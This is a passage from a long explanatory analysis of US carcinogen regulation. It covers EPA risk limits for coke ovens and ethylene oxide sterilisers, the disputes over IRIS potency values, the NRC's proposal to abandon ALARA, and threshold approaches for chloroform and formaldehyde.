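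Both figures are about a tenth of the presumptive limit, so the EPA found the risk acceptable. They are also above 1 in a million, so it considered whether to require further reductions. After looking at the cost and feasibility of more controls, it decided that the existing standards provided an ample margin of safety and did not tighten them on grounds of risk.

The agency also examined who lived near the ovens, which neither maximum individual risk nor incidence reflects. It used the risk from each whole facility, which avoided some of the problems with separate categories. Of the people within 10 kilometres whose risk was at least 1 in a million, 30 percent were African American, compared with 12 percent of the national population. The figure was 56 percent near the two plants in Alabama. Seventeen percent of the people at this level of risk lived in poverty, compared with 13 percent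 nationally.

A separate part of the rule, based on a technology review, required six plants to monitor benzene continuously at their fences and to find the cause if it rose above a set level. In 1989 the EPA had called routine monitoring around plants impractical as a way to check its models. The new monitors serve the narrower purpose of detecting unexpected emissions and do not measure what each resident breathes.

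Environmental groups, including one from Birmingham, Alabama, challenged the rule in court in September 2024, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *The Controversial Coke Oven Rule* (2024). In July 2025, EPA issued an interim rule that changed the compliance deadlines, but it withdrew that rule in October and restored the original dates (EPA 2025). The method for judging risk has stayed the same, and EPA applied the two-step test of 1989 again in June 2026, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants from Hazardous Waste Combustors* (2026).

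## What happens to a limit when the risk estimate changes?

The EPA's presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to risk, but a factory can control only how much gas it releases. To get from one to the other, a regulator divides the acceptable risk by the chemical's unit risk:

allowed concentration = acceptable risk / unit risk

If scientists conclude that a chemical is twice as potent as they had thought, the allowed concentration halves, even though the accepted level of risk stays the same. In 2016 the EPA raised its estimate of ethylene oxide's cancer potency about 60-fold.

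Ethylene oxide is a gas that sterilises equipment too delicate for heat or moisture. Companies use it on half of all medical devices in the United States, about 20 billion a year, according to EPA (2026). The gas also damages DNA, and breathing it raises the risk of breast cancer and of lymphoid cancers, which start in certain white blood cells.

### One gas, several potencies

When the EPA reviewed its standards for commercial sterilisers in 2006, it relied on a California estimate of ethylene oxide's cancer risk that built on the EPA's 1985 assessment. In December 2016 the EPA published a new estimate in IRIS, its database of toxicity values. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026), a submission by eleven groups that want to keep strict limits on the gas, gives the new unit risk as 0.003 per microgram per cubic metre for adults and 0.005 for lifelong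 exposure. The lifelong figure is higher because it includes the multipliers for childhood exposure, which the EPA applied because ethylene oxide causes mutations.

Texas's environmental commission published a competing value in 2020, about 3,000 times lower than the EPA's. California released its own draft in May 2026. Its scientists searched the literature up to April 2026, found no reason to change the EPA's basic approach, and arrived at 0.003 again.

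The table shows the concentration each value allows at a risk of 1 in 10,000. The figures for the older value and for Texas are approximate because they come from Earthjustice's ratios.

| Value | Unit risk (per microgram per cubic metre) | Concentration at 1 in 10,000 (micrograms per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| In use before 2016 | 0.00008 | 1.2 |
| EPA 2016, lifelong exposure | 0.005 | 0.02 |
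| EPA 2016, adults only | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| California draft, 2026 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Texas, 2020 | 0.0000017 | 60 |

Suppose a plant's nearest neighbours breathe 1 microgram per cubic metre for life. Their risk is just within the limit by the older value, 50 times the limit by the 2016 value for lifelong exposure, and one-sixtieth of the limit by the Texas value.

### The workers and the curve

The 2016 value is based on human data, so it needed no extrapolation from rats. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, had followed a large group of sterilisation workers and estimated each one's exposure. Deaths from lymphoid cancer account for about 87 percent of the unit risk, and cases of breast cancer for the rest.

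Among these workers, cancer rates rose quickly at low exposures and then levelled off. The EPA fitted a "two-piece linear spline", which is two straight lines joined at a bend, with the steeper line at low exposures. Texas used a standard form of the Cox model, in which the cancer rate is the background rate multiplied by e^(βx), where x is the worker's total exposure and β is a constant. If β is positive, this curve always gets steeper as exposure rises.

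In an invented example, workers with 100 units of exposure have a cancer rate 50 percent above normal, and workers with 10,000 units have a rate 60 percent above normal. A spline that bends at 100 units starts with a slope of 0.5 percent per unit. An exponential curve through the highest point starts at about 0.005 percent per unit, about a hundredth as much. A neighbour's exposure is at the low end, where the two curves differ most.

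Texas also left out breast cancer, but if breast cancer supplies only 13 percent of the EPA's figure, that omission can explain little of the 3,000-fold difference. The state defended its curve by showing that the EPA's model predicted more lymphoid cancer deaths than had occurred among the NIOSH workers, a comparison it called a reality check. The EPA replied that Texas had adjusted too little for the healthy worker effect, using 15 or 16 percent when the data indicated 22 to 28 percent.

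A federal appeals court accepted that reply in 2024, in *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*, and upheld the agency's use of the 2016 value. A National Academies committee that reviewed the Texas assessment in 2025 did not support Texas's choice of model either, and thought a two-piece spline might better reflect the shape of the exposure-response curve at low exposures. The evidence favours the EPA's value over the Texas one, but it does not show that the line stays as steep down to the concentrations that neighbours breathe.

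### From acceptable to unacceptable

In 2006 the EPA found that its 1994 standards for sterilisers already provided an ample margin of safety. In 2024 the agency found that the emissions it allowed could give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of 8,000 in a million, 80 times the presumptive limit.

The potency estimate had changed in between, but the acceptable risk had not. The EPA had also learned more about the plants, having earlier assumed that no gas escaped from the rooms where workers handled sterilised goods. The new potency estimate had the larger effect on the result. The same emissions would carry a risk of about 130 in a million with the older value, only a little above the limit, and about 3 in a million with the Texas value.

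The 2024 rule required the largest plants to remove 99.99 percent of the gas leaving their sterilisation chambers, and set limits for sources that had none. The EPA expected the rule to cut emissions by about 90 percent. It also expected the number of people with a cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 to fall from 85,000 to zero, and the number of cancers to fall from eight a year to one every five years.

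In July 2025 President Trump exempted some plants from the steriliser rule under section 112, which allows two-year exemptions for national security if the necessary technology is unavailable. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 41 facilities received exemptions. They may follow the older standards until two years after the rule's deadlines.

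The claim about technology looks doubtful. According to the industry's own data, half of sterilisers already removed 99.9 percent of the gas from the rooms where products air out. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) also reports that the equipment was readily available. It describes an exempted plant near Richmond, Virginia, where a faulty valve released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide in April 2026. The plant's state permit allows 400 pounds a year.

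### May the EPA review the risk twice?

In March 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind the risk-based limits, on two grounds. The main one, set out in the Federal Register (2026), is legal and would apply however dangerous the gas is.

Since 1990, section 112 has required the EPA to begin with limits based on what good equipment can achieve. Within eight years, the agency must review the remaining risk and tighten the limits if they do not provide an ample margin of safety. It must also review the available technology at least every eight years. The EPA now argues that it may review the risk only once, because Congress called for repeated reviews of technology but not of risk. It did the risk review for sterilisers in 2006. The agency adds that Congress wanted companies to have a final answer, and that it had never completed a second risk review before 2024.

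Earthjustice answers that an agency with the power to decide something normally has the power to reconsider it, and that nothing in section 112 takes that power away. It argues that the act requires a new risk review whenever the EPA sets new technology standards. The groups also object that the EPA claims the authority to withdraw a risk-based limit while denying that it can tighten one.

The contrast between the two reviews is good evidence that Congress did not require the EPA to repeat the risk review on a fixed schedule, but weaker evidence that it forbade a second one. The EPA's 2006 statement also counts against its new reading. Commenters had asked the agency to allow for future changes that might raise the risk, and it declined on the grounds that it had authority to "revisit (and revise, if necessary) any rulemaking". The EPA now says this referred to technology reviews.

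If the EPA is right about the law, the 1 in 10,000 figure would stay in force, but each limit would permanently depend on the potency estimate used at its single review, even if the science later changed. The agency could still tighten limits through technology reviews, where it says it accepts higher costs for more dangerous pollutants. But those reviews do not have to reduce anyone's risk to an acceptable level.

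### A factor of five

Second, the EPA argues that the 2016 value is too uncertain to support a limit. It cites a 2019 memorandum on the lymphoid cancer data by Paul White, of its research office. Choosing another plausible curve could have lowered the value by a factor of up to two. Using the central estimate instead of the upper confidence limit could have lowered it by a factor of up to three, and making both changes by a factor of up to five.

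A risk estimate one-fifth as high would allow 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre instead of 0.02. It would also reduce the highest risk that the EPA found in 2024 from 8,000 to 1,600 in a million, which is still 16 times the presumptive limit of 1 in 10,000. That plant would have to cut its emissions by about 94 percent, instead of 99 percent, to meet the limit. The uncertainty White described is therefore a reason to consider a looser limit, but a poor reason to have no risk-based limit. Some of the 85,000 people would no longer be above 1 in 10,000, and the technology-based standards that the EPA means to keep might be enough for some plants. The agency has not proposed another risk estimate that could be used to check this.

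The proposal also presents White's range as if the risk could only be lower than the IRIS value, calling ethylene oxide "five times safer" than that value suggests. But White was describing how low the estimate might have been, and Earthjustice quotes his warning that the 2016 value "should not be considered a worst-case analysis", because some other curves that fitted the data gave higher risks.

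Choosing between the central estimate and the upper bound is partly a policy decision. The EPA chose 1 in 10,000 partly to match past decisions, which had mostly relied on upper bounds. If it now keeps that number but compares it with central estimates, it will permit more risk than before without having openly decided to.

The EPA mentions two 2025 studies as new evidence but does not explain what they found. One extends the follow-up of the NIOSH workers to 62 years and, according to Earthjustice, again finds that deaths from breast cancer rise most steeply at low exposures. The other, a study of male chemical workers at Union Carbide, favours the kind of curve that Texas used. The second study gives the EPA some support, but it provides no evidence about breast cancer in women.

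### The gas the body makes

Human metabolism produces ethylene oxide, and critics say this makes the 2016 value absurd. In a memorandum to EPA staff, the agency's deputy administrator repeats the criticism that the value is at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the body (Fotouhi, 2026).

He does not state the risk level behind this comparison, and the strength of the objection depends on it. Under the 2016 value, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.0002 micrograms per cubic metre. Ten thousand times that is 2 micrograms, which carries a risk of 1 in 100 if risk rises in a straight line with concentration. That is a high risk to attribute to normal metabolism, but not an impossible one. If he instead means the concentration at 1 in 10,000, the body's own gas would be equivalent to 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and the same straight line would imply that everybody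 gets cancer from it.

The reply is the additivity argument, that inhaled gas adds to whatever the body already makes. In 2021, the EPA's research office similarly explained that the IRIS value measures the increase in risk above any existing background. The workers NIOSH studied all produced the gas naturally, so differences between them reflect what they inhaled.

Additivity supports a straight line at low doses but doesn't show how steep it is, so it doesn't justify Earthjustice's further claim that natural production calls for a stricter value. Researchers could use the natural level to check the slope if they could measure that level reliably. If the 2016 slope then predicted more lymphoid and breast cancer than people actually get, it would be wrong at those doses. The EPA told the court in *Huntsman* that nobody could yet measure such low levels with confidence.

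### Who decides how potent a chemical is?

Fotouhi's memorandum, dated 27 April 2026, applies to far more than ethylene oxide. Since 1996 the EPA's research office had produced the IRIS assessments, and the offices that write rules on air, water, waste and chemicals had generally used them. Fotouhi gave those offices the job of judging how toxic a chemical is. He also told them to review their past uses of IRIS values and decide whether any rules need to change. The existing values remain public, with a new disclaimer.

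Fotouhi gives several reasons. Congress never authorised IRIS by statute. Choosing a curve or a safety factor involves policy as well as science, and the right choice may depend on the law an office is carrying out. The pesticide program already does its own assessments. Staff in the program offices had complained that they had little part in IRIS assessments and lost time reconciling the assessments with their own legal duties. He also repeats the old complaint that cautious assumptions accumulate, such as those used to extrapolate from rodents to people.

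Ethylene oxide does not fit that last problem well, because its risk estimate is based on human data. His argument about policy is stronger. Choosing an upper confidence limit is partly a policy decision, and an official who is accountable for a rule has some right to make it.

In its objection, Earthjustice says the EPA put IRIS in a separate office run by scientists to protect it from the pressures of rule-making. The 2016 value took ten years and went through outside peer review and public comment, while Fotouhi changed the system without either. The groups also say he has cast doubt on every value in the database.

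A fixed risk limit makes this objection stronger. Under the two-step test, the EPA may not excuse an unacceptable risk because a product is useful, yet its announcement of the proposed repeal emphasizes the supply of medical devices. An office that cannot weigh that supply against the cancer risk, and does not want to defend a risk above 1 in 10,000, can reach the same result by choosing a lower potency estimate. Separating the estimate of potency from the decision about the limit made this harder. It also kept two offices from using different potency estimates for the same chemical, which was the original purpose of IRIS.

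According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Rule Targets 15 Air Toxics, Drops Ethylene Oxide Limits* (2026), the EPA has already dropped proposed ethylene oxide controls from a separate rule for smaller chemical plants. The EPA accepted comments on the proposed repeal of the steriliser limits until 15 May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Until it does, the 2024 limits remain law, and many sterilisers without an exemption face a deadline in April 2027.

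## Is reducing exposure as far as reasonable enough?

Radiation regulators had to deal with a carcinogen that has no known safe dose well before the EPA did. They combined a legal dose limit with a duty to keep doses further below it wherever that is reasonable, rather than relying on one acceptable-risk number. They call this duty ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable".

In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommended keeping exposure "as low as practicable", an early version of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). ALARA dates from 1971 in the United States, according to Nuclear News. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and most other civilian uses of radioactive material, proposed to abolish the ALARA duty but keep the linear no-threshold model on which it is based.

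### Limits that allow a large risk

American regulators state radiation limits in rem. A rem is 10 millisieverts, about the dose from a whole-body CT scan, and a millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of a rem. The NRC allows a worker 5 rem a year and a member of the public 100 mrem.

Some radiation injuries, such as damage to the skin, have a threshold. A limit set below that threshold protects everyone from them, so there is no reason to go lower. For cancer, a limit only caps the risk, and under the linear no-threshold model, reducing exposure further still prevents some cancers.

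The dose cap is high. In its proposed rule, the NRC uses a fatal cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem. Someone who received 100 mrem a year for 70 years would accumulate 7 rem and have a risk of 3.5 in 1,000, which is 35 times the EPA's presumptive limit for hazardous air pollutants. A worker who received 5 rem a year for 45 years would accumulate 225 rem and have a risk of about 11 percent, which is over a hundred times the benchmark OSHA uses for workplace carcinogens.

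The NRC says it chose the worker limit in 1991 so that the risk of fatal cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. A job that killed one worker in nine would be far more dangerous than ordinary work, so the comparison makes sense only if actual doses are far below the limit. In practice, workers rarely receive even a small fraction of it, which the NRC attributes to the companies' own efforts, mostly based on ALARA. The duty to reduce doses below the limit has therefore provided much of workers' protection.

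The EPA's two-step test for air pollutants has a similar structure, but its ceiling on risk is much lower, so less depends on the second step.

### The price of a rem

ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") sets no particular dose at which a plant can stop reducing exposure, because under the linear model avoiding one rem prevents the same expected harm whether a worker is close to the limit or far below it. The plant stops when the next reduction would cost too much. Doses are totaled in person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

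In its guidance, the NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. It calculated this figure by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per rem by the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, $5,200 per person-rem equals about $10 million for each death avoided.

Suppose 20 workers have to repair a pump and would each receive half a rem, or 10 person-rem in total. The plant can halve the dose with a layer of shielding. It could then halve the remaining dose by adding a second layer, or eliminate it by buying a robot.

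| Measure | Cost | Dose avoided (person-rem) | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer of shielding | $20,000 | 5 | $4,000 |
| Second layer | $20,000 | 2.5 | $8,000 |
| Robot instead of second layer | $100,000 | 5 | $20,000 |

At $5,200 per person-rem, the plant should put up only the first layer. A dose limit alone would not require even that layer, because each worker would receive just a tenth of the annual limit.

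The plant could also use 40 workers for half as long each. This would halve each worker's dose but leave the total at 10 person-rem, just as a taller chimney spreads a pollutant over more people. The NRC lists extra workers among the measures that a plant can compare with the cost of an avoided person-rem. Under the linear model, however, extra workers avoid no person-rem and only help keep each worker's dose within the limit.

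The cost test also cannot replace the limit. If one worker would receive 8 rem, and a $60,000 tool would cut that to 4, the tool costs $15,000 per person-rem and fails the test. The limit still requires the company to buy the tool or protect the worker another way.

Under ALARA, the regulator therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable when choosing the limit and the price. The $5,200 figure is a policy choice, as is 1 in 10,000. The advantage of setting a price is that companies make cheap reductions in risk at any dose, whereas a fixed risk number gives them no reason to do better once they comply.

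### The executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. It told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider adopting "determinate radiation limits" instead. As Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order said that the model and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis and led to irrational results, such as requiring nuclear plants to protect people from doses below natural levels.

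That result is not irrational if the linear model is right, because a plant's radiation adds to the natural dose. Whether a reduction is worth its cost is a separate question, which ALARA is supposed to address.

The Energy Department acted first, removing ALARA from its regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang. Those regulations cover the department's reactors and some run by contractors, including those in its pilot programme for new designs. In July 2025 the department's Idaho National Laboratory recommended eliminating ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public.

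### What the NRC proposed

The NRC kept the no-threshold model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a limit below which radiation would cause no cancer, because nobody has established such a threshold. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well under the 5 rem that a worker may receive in a year. A limit that eliminated the cancer risk might therefore have to be stricter than the present one.

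Kriha, Hill and Craddock think keeping the no-threshold model makes the rule easier to defend in court (*NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The NRC rejected three petitions against the model in 2021 after a long review, and little new evidence has appeared since.

The main dose limits would also stay, although plants could apply for higher limits for the public in particular cases. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in a year if the total for that year and the previous four did not exceed 25 rem. This is consistent with the linear model, in which only the total dose matters. But the proposal sets no lifetime limit, and Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure.

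In place of ALARA, the NRC would require a "graded approach to dose management", with stronger measures as doses approach the limit. Its examples for workers are:

- above 100 mrem a year, the company must train the worker
- above 500 mrem, it must monitor the worker's individual dose
- above 5 rem, it must use a special procedure for exceeding the limit.

Kriha and colleagues point out that the first two are existing requirements. Neither requires the company to reduce anybody's dose. The $5,200 test would remain in guidance as one acceptable way to decide whether further protection is worthwhile. A plant could skip the analysis for members of the public if it expected none of them to receive 25 mrem a year or more.

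The reason for reducing doses below the limit would also change. Under ALARA, a plant makes these reductions to prevent cancers. The NRC now says that they are not in themselves necessary for public safety and serve to keep doses from exceeding the limit.

### From 10 to 25 millirem

The proposal would also loosen the standard for effluents, the radioactive gases and liquids a plant releases in normal operation. The standard, which applies to the estimated dose of a hypothetical person with the highest exposure, would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year.

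The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at 10 mrem a year adds a risk of fatal cancer of 3.5 in 10,000, and that 25 mrem a year over the same period adds 8.7 in 10,000. The agency calls both risks small compared with the roughly 1 in 5 chance of dying of cancer anyway. But most industrial risks look small by that comparison, including a risk of 1 in 1,000, which the EPA would presume unacceptable from a factory.

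The NRC chose its old limit on air emissions so that the EPA could find that it provided an "ample margin of safety" under the Clean Air Act, and so would not have to regulate the same plants separately. The NRC believes that 25 mrem would still support that finding, but the EPA has to make it. For its finding on the old standard, the EPA relied on studies of air emissions from 412 facilities. Most gave nobody more than 1 mrem a year, and none gave anyone more than 10. If releases stay that low, the new standard will make little difference to health.

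A plant could also exceed 25 mrem, but it would then have to consider corrective measures. If none were worth the cost, it could propose a higher level for itself, below the public limit of 100 mrem. According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026), an NRC official said at a public meeting in August that plants would still have to record their effluents "down to zero" and that 25 mrem was the level at which they must report them. The California Attorney General (2026), in a comment on behalf of several states, objected to the higher emissions and called the graded approach "nebulous".

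The NRC expects the whole proposal to save industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings were "quite small" and that workers might cancel them out by demanding more pay if their doses rose.

The savings come to about $10.5 million a year, which at the NRC's own price for a person-rem is the value of avoiding roughly 2,000 person-rem. If the rule raised the total annual dose by more than that, it would do more harm than good by the agency's own test. Spread over 100,000 workers, 2,000 person-rem is only 20 mrem each, less than half a percent of the annual limit, but it would be expected to cause about one cancer death for each year of such exposure.

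### Does ALARA have a stopping point?

Most criticism of ALARA concerns how people apply it. The NRC says plant operators have come to feel that they must use any available way of reducing dose, however little it achieves, because an inspector might otherwise penalise them. Companies set their own dollar values for avoiding a person-rem, which vary widely and are generally well above $5,200. The American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, has also complained that a process meant to balance costs and benefits often becomes an effort to minimise dose.

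The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a rule that drivers must go "as slow as reasonably achievable" below a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* reports his view that uncertainty about what counts as reasonable is hard on reactor designers. They have to decide how much shielding to include before they know what a regulator will consider reasonable. The analogy only partly supports him, because American traffic law generally requires drivers to go slower than the posted limit when conditions make that speed unsafe.

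These complaints are plausible, and even Bahadori, who approves of ALARA, says people have "consistently misinterpreted" it. But the complaints are about the lack of a set price for avoiding exposure. The pump example has a clear stopping point, and the NRC could have written $5,200 into its rules as the most that anyone must spend to avoid a person-rem. It considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently. It is hard to see why a price would work as guidance under the graded approach but not under ALARA.

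The projected savings also suggest that the burden is modest. Removing ALARA is projected to save companies $9.53 million a year, less than would be expected if it forced them into huge and pointless expense. The NRC would reply that existing plants may keep their present programmes and that it could not quantify all the benefits. The largest benefits might come from new reactors, but the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) argues that the agency has not shown that the benefits justify such a broad revision, or compared it with cheaper alternatives.

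### Keeping the model without the duty

Critics say the NRC's proposal is inconsistent with the science the agency accepts. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the agency reaffirmed that no level of radiation is safe and then proposed to allow higher exposures to save the industry money.

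A regulator can consistently accept the linear model's estimate of risk and still decide that any dose below the limit is tolerable. But the NRC would then have to defend a lifetime risk of 3.5 in 1,000 for the public, and up to 11 percent for a worker, as acceptable without any general duty to reduce exposure further. Its main defence is that hardly anybody receives doses large enough to carry these risks, but that is partly because of ALARA, so it is a weak reason for removing ALARA.

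The agency also emphasises that very low doses may carry no risk. The worker studies do not rule this out below about 2 rem, but the uncertainty is a reason to put a lower price on each person-rem rather than to stop counting low doses.

The 25-mrem cutoff for public doses is harder to reconcile with the model. Suppose a plant gives 100,000 people 10 mrem each a year, and a filter costing $1 million a year would halve those doses. The filter would avoid 500 person-rem a year at $2,000 each, well below the value the NRC assigns to avoiding one. Under the proposed guidance, the plant would not have to consider the filter, because nobody receives 25 mrem. Few plants could expose so many people to so much, but the example shows that the cutoff can exclude measures that the agency's own figures would justify.

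It is uncertain how much doses would rise in practice. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that Nieh expects little change at large existing reactors. Their operators already have equipment and habits that they may keep. New reactors start without either, and their designers could save money by leaving out shielding that ALARA would have required.

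The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, and in March officials said they were on course to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The NRC does not appear to have issued this rule by early December. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated in September, lists its planned date as 17 February 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the companies and hospitals that the NRC licenses must still follow ALARA.

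## When can a carcinogen be given a safe dose?

The NRC kept the linear no-threshold model for radiation because it found no agreed alternative, but toxicologists have one for a few chemicals. If they can show how a chemical causes tumours and that the process starts only above a certain dose, a regulator can return to the older method of finding a dose that does no harm and dividing it by a safety factor. The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines describe when its scientists should use this method.

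The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 required the EPA to revise its 1986 guidelines, or explain why it would not follow the National Academy's advice, before it issued any limits based on remaining risk. The agency published a first draft of the revision in 1996, and its Science Advisory Board reviewed drafts three times.

### Data before defaults

A default is an assumption that an assessor makes when data are lacking, such as the straight line from the point of departure to zero. In 1986 the EPA treated linearity as the normal starting point. The EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) explains the newer approach, in which assessors first analyse what scientists know about the particular chemical and use defaults only to fill the gaps.

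Whether a carcinogen can be given a safe dose depends mainly on its mode of action, the sequence of key biological events by which it causes tumours. A key event is an observable step that is necessary for the tumours to occur. A mutation or the death of liver cells could be a key event.

Proposing a plausible sequence of key events is easy, so the guidelines include tests for it. The key events should happen before the tumours, and at doses no higher than those that cause tumours. Blocking a key event or stopping the exposure should reduce the number of tumours. Different laboratories should get the same results, and the proposal should fit what biologists know about cancer. The assessor also has to consider whether the chemical might cause the tumours in another way, particularly by mutation.

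If the proposal passes, the assessor asks whether the same events could happen in people, and whether some people, such as children, would be especially sensitive. The answers determine the method:

| What the evidence shows | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| The chemical causes tumours by mutation | Draws a straight line, usually with extra multipliers for childhood exposure |
| The mode of action is unknown | Draws a straight line |
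| The mode of action is known and risk is nonlinear at low doses | Fits a biological model or sets a reference dose |
| A linear and a nonlinear mode both operate | Uses both methods |
| The mode of action does not occur in people | Disregards those tumours |

A reference dose is a daily intake that the EPA considers unlikely to pose an appreciable risk over a lifetime, even for sensitive people. Assessors calculate it much as toxicologists calculated acceptable daily intakes.

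Setting a reference dose does not require proof of a threshold. The guidelines call a curve "nonlinear" if its slope is zero at zero dose. This includes curves on which every dose carries some risk, such as one where risk rises with the square of the dose.

The EPA therefore only partly abandoned the linear model. It is still the default for chemicals that cause mutations and for those whose mode of action nobody has established. Under the guidelines, assessors generally should not use a nonlinear method when the mode of action is uncertain, because the agency considers a linear one usually more protective.

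### Kidney tumours in male rats

Some animal tumours are not evidence of a risk to humans. Limonene, which gives orange peel its smell, causes kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or in mice. The livers of male rats make large amounts of a protein called alpha-2u-globulin. Limonene binds to it and makes it harder to break down, so it builds up in the kidney and kills cells there. The surviving cells divide to replace the dead ones, and some eventually form tumours.

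Males of one rat strain do not make the protein in their livers, and limonene does not give them kidney tumours. People don't make it either. In 1991 the EPA decided that kidney tumours that arise through this protein should not count as evidence of a cancer risk to humans. But an assessor has to show that the protein is responsible, because chemicals can also cause kidney tumours in male rats in other ways.

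### Chloroform

The EPA accepted a nonlinear mode of action for chloroform in its 2001 assessment. An enzyme in the liver and kidney converts chloroform to phosgene, a highly reactive poison that kills cells. The surviving cells divide to replace them, and if the dosing continues for months, so does the regrowth. Each time a cell divides, it may make an error in copying its DNA, and after enough errors a tumour can develop.

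The best evidence comes from giving mice similar daily doses of chloroform in different ways. It caused liver tumours when experimenters put it into the animals' stomachs in corn oil, one large dose at a time, but not when the mice drank it in water throughout the day. If chloroform caused tumours by direct mutation, the total dose should have mattered more than how quickly the animals received it. The large single doses killed liver cells and caused regrowth, while the doses in water did not.

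Other tests support the same conclusion. Mice without the enzyme do not suffer the injury, which supports the view that phosgene causes it. Most tests for mutations have been negative. Pathologists re-examined kidney tissue from the Jorgenson experiment, the source of the tumour counts used earlier to illustrate the straight line, and found lasting injury in rats given the two highest doses but not in those given lower ones.

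The match between injury and tumours isn't perfect. At the next dose down, 7 of 148 rats had kidney tumours (4.7 percent), compared with 5 of 301 untreated rats (1.7 percent). Chance could explain the difference, but a critic could say the experiment was too small to show that the risk disappears when the injury does.

The EPA based its reference dose on a different kind of harm, liver damage in beagles that had received chloroform in toothpaste for seven and a half years. The lower limit on the dose that produced the damage in an extra 10 percent of dogs was 1.2 milligrams per kilogram per day, and dividing that by 100 gives about 0.01 milligrams. The agency considered this dose protective against cancer too, because its point of departure for the rats' kidney tumours was 23 milligrams, about 2,300 times higher.

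A straight line from that point of departure to zero gives a cancer risk of about 43 in a million at the same 0.01 milligrams. That estimate is well above the common benchmark of 1 in a million, but a regulator who accepts the mode of action would consider the dose safe.

### A goal of zero

The EPA's first attempt to apply this finding to drinking water ended in court. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the agency to set a goal for each contaminant at a level that causes no known or expected harm to health and allows an "adequate margin of safety". The goal is not enforceable, but the EPA must set the legal limit as close to it as is feasible. For carcinogens, the agency's practice was to set the goal at zero.

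In March 1998, after an expert panel had reviewed the evidence on chloroform, the EPA proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion. In December it set the goal at zero instead. It still accepted that chloroform probably had a nonlinear mode of action, but it wanted more time for scientific review before departing from its usual practice.

An industry group sued, and in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the goal of zero. Judge Stephen Williams, who had written the 1987 opinion on carcinogenic dyes, reasoned that the act required the EPA to use the best science available when it made its decision, and that the agency could not ignore that science because later research might change the conclusion.

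The EPA lost because it had acted against its own scientific conclusion that chloroform has a threshold. The court did not decide whether that conclusion was correct. The ruling helps companies much less where an agency has not reached such a conclusion.

In 2006 the EPA set the goal for chloroform in drinking water at 70 parts per billion, using the same reference dose as in 1998, 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is 0.7 milligrams a day, which would allow 350 parts per billion in two litres of water if the adult took in no other chloroform. In 1998 the agency had assigned 80 percent of the permitted dose to drinking water, which gives 280 parts per billion, or roughly 300. By 2006 it assigned only 20 percent, to leave room for chloroform from showers, air and food. This policy choice cut the goal to about a quarter of its earlier level, even though the agreed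 safe dose had not changed.

### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde is a much harder case because it both kills cells and damages DNA. Manufacturers use it in plastics, paints and glues for wood products, and the United States produces and imports a total of 1 billion to 5 billion pounds a year. Burning fuel and decaying leaves also release it, and the human body makes it.

In August 2024 the EPA's IRIS program concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose and upper throat partly by mutation, and used a linear method to estimate the risk. The unit risk, including the multipliers for childhood, was about 1.1 in 100,000 per microgram per cubic metre. In December the EPA's chemicals office used this work in an evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires the agency to decide whether a chemical's uses pose an "unreasonable risk" without considering costs.

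A year later, under a new administration, the same office proposed to abandon the linear estimate. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) concluded that keeping formaldehyde below 0.3 parts per million (ppm), a level chosen to prevent irritation of the eyes and nose, would also prevent cancer, and that calculating a cancer risk was therefore unnecessary.

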